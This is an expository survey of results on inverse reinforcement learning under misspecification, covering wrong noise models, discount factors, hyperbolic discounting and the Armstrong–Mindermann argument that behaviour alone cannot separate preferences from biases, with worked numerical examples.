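An observer who assumes the wrong model of noisy behaviour can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms with ten boxes each and then opens one box. The first room has one box worth 1 and nine worth 0, and in the second room every box is worth 0.9. With β = 1 and no discounting, a maximum-causal-entropy agent picks the second room 68% of the time, because it values randomness as well as reward and can choose randomly among ten good boxes there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the second room is better, although the best box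 is in the first.

None of the three models fits people exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, who found observable differences between human data and data generated from these models.

### Small errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

The 2023 paper also shows that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities cannot be sure of finding the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed. However small the error, the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one can be 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

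Suppose a person discounts with γ₂ but the observer assumes γ₁. If two rewards differ by shaping with γ₂, the person behaves the same way under both, so the observer learns the same reward from both. But the distance between the two rewards, measured using γ₁, can be almost 1, so no learned reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both. The same argument applies when the observer assumes the wrong transition probabilities, with redistribution in place of shaping.

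Suppose a project costs 90 now and pays 101 a year later, and a person has a discount factor of 0.90. To them the project is worth −90 + 0.90 × 101 = 0.9. An observer who knows their noise level can infer this value from how often they invest. But if the observer assumes a factor of 0.89, the true reward makes the project worth −0.11, so it isn't in the feasible set. The set contains the reward that gives 200 now and −223.7 a year later, which is worth 0.9 at a factor of 0.89. At the person's real factor it is worth −1.3, so a program that optimised it with the correct factor would turn down a project that the person wants.

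A small error in the odds can have a similar effect. Suppose a raffle ticket wins 25% of the time, and a person values a win at 300 and a loss at −96. The ticket is worth 3 to them, so they turn it down for an alternative worth 4. If the observer thinks the ticket wins 26% of the time, the same rewards make it worth 6.96, and the true reward is no longer consistent with the person's choice.

These errors matter less for someone who only wants to rank policies in the same environment. A noisy chooser's action frequencies reveal the shortfalls of their actions under their real discount factor, and every reward in the observer's set reproduces those shortfalls under the assumed factor. If the observer uses the learned reward with the same wrong factor, the error in the reward almost cancels the error in the factor. In the example, investing correctly comes out best under every feasible reward.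 The errors cause problems when somebody later corrects the factor but keeps the learned reward, or reads that reward as a description of what the person values.

Both examples also involve large rewards that nearly cancel, so bounding the size of rewards limits the damage, as it does when the odds really change. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but point out that the observer must then be sure the set contains the true reward.

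The two theorems apply to any behavioural model in which shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour the same, including all three standard ones. This is inconvenient because researchers often pick γ somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount vary widely. By contrast, an error in β, however large, does not change the policy order.

Errors in the observed frequencies can be just as damaging. With β = 1, a person with the reward (0.04, 0.03, 0) chooses a, b and c with frequencies of 33.9%, 33.6% and 32.6%. Reversing the signs of the rewards gives 32.8%, 33.1% and 34.1%. Each frequency changes by less than two percentage points, but the ranking of all lotteries reverses. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove it, because a large reward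 can consist almost entirely of shaping. The minimum has to apply to what remains after removing the shaping.

### People who discount hyperbolically

The standard models use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with a factor of 1/(1 + kt) for some k > 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can learn about such people's rewards from their behaviour.

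In one example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying, they can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home (0). Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the three steps weights of 1, ½ and ⅓. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting never leads to such reversals.

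What the person does depends on how they deal with the reversal.

| Type of agent | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve: makes a new plan at each step and expects to follow it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated: foresees the change of mind | Goes home without buying |

All three agents have the same reward and the same discounting. An observer who watches the naïve agent and assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice must conclude that buying a membership and going home is at least as good as going straight home, because every feasible reward supports this ranking. The ranking is false, because the agent loses 1 by buying the membership and gets nothing in return.

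Even with the right model of behaviour, an observer may not be able to identify the reward exactly. Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of the three types and prove that the behaviour of a noisy naïve or sophisticated agent determines the reward only up to a modified kind of shaping. Like ordinary shaping, it changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, but these are the values the agent calculates by its own way of planning. No simple formula gives the new rewards, though the observer can compute them by working backwards from the last step.

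This ambiguity can leave the optimal policy undetermined. Suppose a second person has a reward of 1 for buying, 14 for exercising and −30 for what follows. At the gym, exercising is worth 14 − 15 = −1 to them, as it is to the first person. At the start, their best plan is to buy and go home, which is worth 1, the same as the first person's best plan. If both are naïve and equally noisy, they behave identically. But for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the best policy under the first reward is to buy and exercise, which is worth 8.9. Under the second reward, buying and exercising is worth −10.7, and the best policy is to buy and go home.

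Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the weight the person gives to the next step equals γ. The problem affects anyone who wants to use the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning program, because such programs discount exponentially, but not an observer who only wants to predict the same person in the same environment.

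### Preferences and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they make decisions. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

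Every reward fits every policy, because some planner produces π whatever the reward. If a person always takes a, the following explanations all fit:

- They choose the best outcome, and their reward is (1, 0, 0).
- They choose the worst outcome, and their reward is (−1, 0, 0).
- They take a whatever they want, and their reward is (0, 0, 0).
- They take a out of habit, and their reward is (3, 4, 0).

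With no assumption about the planner, the feasible set contains all rewards, and the dominance order contains only exact ties. Unlike with an optimal agent, watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because every reward can be paired with a planner that fits the person's behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a program does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss possible.

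The usual response in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R gives π. But the first three explanations above are hardly more complex than π, since a few lines of code turn any policy into such a pair. They are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour, including a human's.

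A realistic explanation is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer and support this with qualitative arguments. Their result also depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. They therefore restrict the result to languages they consider reasonable.

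Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits, then so does the reward −R paired with a planner that negates any reward it is given before applying p. This adds only two negations to the explanation, so an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person is pursuing their goals or the exact opposite. These conclusions still hold if the measure of simplicity counts the programs' running time as well as their length.

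When two scientific theories make identical predictions, either will do for making predictions. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of general relativity and an alternative that no data could distinguish from it. The choice between reward functions that explain the same behaviour does matter, because a program that maximises R and a program that maximises −R do opposite things.

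Manipulation raises the same difficulty. If an advertisement tricks somebody into buying a product, a program that assumes they are rational infers that they like the product. But everything they do also fits another explanation, that their reward is unchanged and the advertisement overrode their judgement.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these will be enough for a program to infer the rest from data.

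The way a person reaches a decision may also be evidence of what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She might call because she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold that pair, or because she wants Bob to win and has taken his confidence as a sign that he does. The decision is the same, but examining her reasoning would show whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still need to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

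Researchers have also built models with specific human biases. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with a tendency to discount hyperbolically, and Singh and colleagues modelled several attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that more accurate models reduce these errors. This finding is somewhat reassuring, since the theorems describe the worst case. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour itself from data and ran into significant practical difficulties.

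Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies people who are still finding out what they like. If someone chooses *a* because they haven't yet tried *b*, their choice doesn't show how much they would like *b*.

A different kind of evidence can reveal that a model is wrong. If the person who always takes a also tells us that they would rather have b, habit becomes a plausible explanation. But a program that just combines the constraints will miss this conflict. The demonstrations imply r_a ≥ r_b and the statement implies r_b ≥ r_a, so the program concludes that r_a = r_b and the person is indifferent. It finds the conflict only if the statement includes a margin, for example that b is better by at least 1. The observer also needs a model of the statement, because people can misreport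 what they want.

### Looser models and sparser orders

An observer who doubts the assumed model of behaviour can replace it with one that assumes less. This enlarges the feasible set, making it more likely to contain the true reward. The larger set can remove comparisons from the dominance order but never add any.

Sometimes an observer can allow for more than one model of behaviour and still rank most pairs of lotteries. For a person who chooses a, b and c with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy model puts the reward of b 61% of the way from that of c to that of a, and the quadratic model puts it 40% of the way. An observer who thinks that one of the two models is right but doesn't know which can keep both rewards. The two rewards rank 93% of random pairs of lotteries in the same way, and the other 7% become incomparable.

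Neither model allows for habit. Suppose the same person has the reward (3, 4, 0) and takes *a* most often only because they are used to it. The table gives the proportion of random pairs that the observer ranks under different assumptions, and the proportion ranked wrongly.

| What the observer assumes about the person | Pairs ranked | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward plus entropy | 100% | 21% |
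| Takes better outcomes more often | 67% | 8% |
| Takes the best outcome most often | 33% | 8% |
| Loses at most 40% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, on average | 11% | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the second assumption with the third halves the number of ranked pairs without removing any mistakes. Both assumptions wrongly imply that outcome *a* is best, which causes all the mistakes. Loosening a model of behaviour makes the ranking more reliable only if it removes the false implication.

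The fourth assumption is a bound on suboptimality, like those in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. It holds for this person, who loses 25% of the gap. It allows b or c to be the best outcome, so a and b become incomparable, as they should. Some useful comparisons remain, such as that a for certain is better than a gamble that gives b a third of the time and c otherwise.

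The observer cannot tell from the person's choices whether 40% is the right limit. With a limit of 20%, the observer would exclude the true reward and rank a for certain above a gamble that gives b 80% of the time and c otherwise. This ranking would be wrong, because a is worth 3 to this person and the gamble is worth 3.2. With a limit above 50%, the observer could not rank any two different lotteries.
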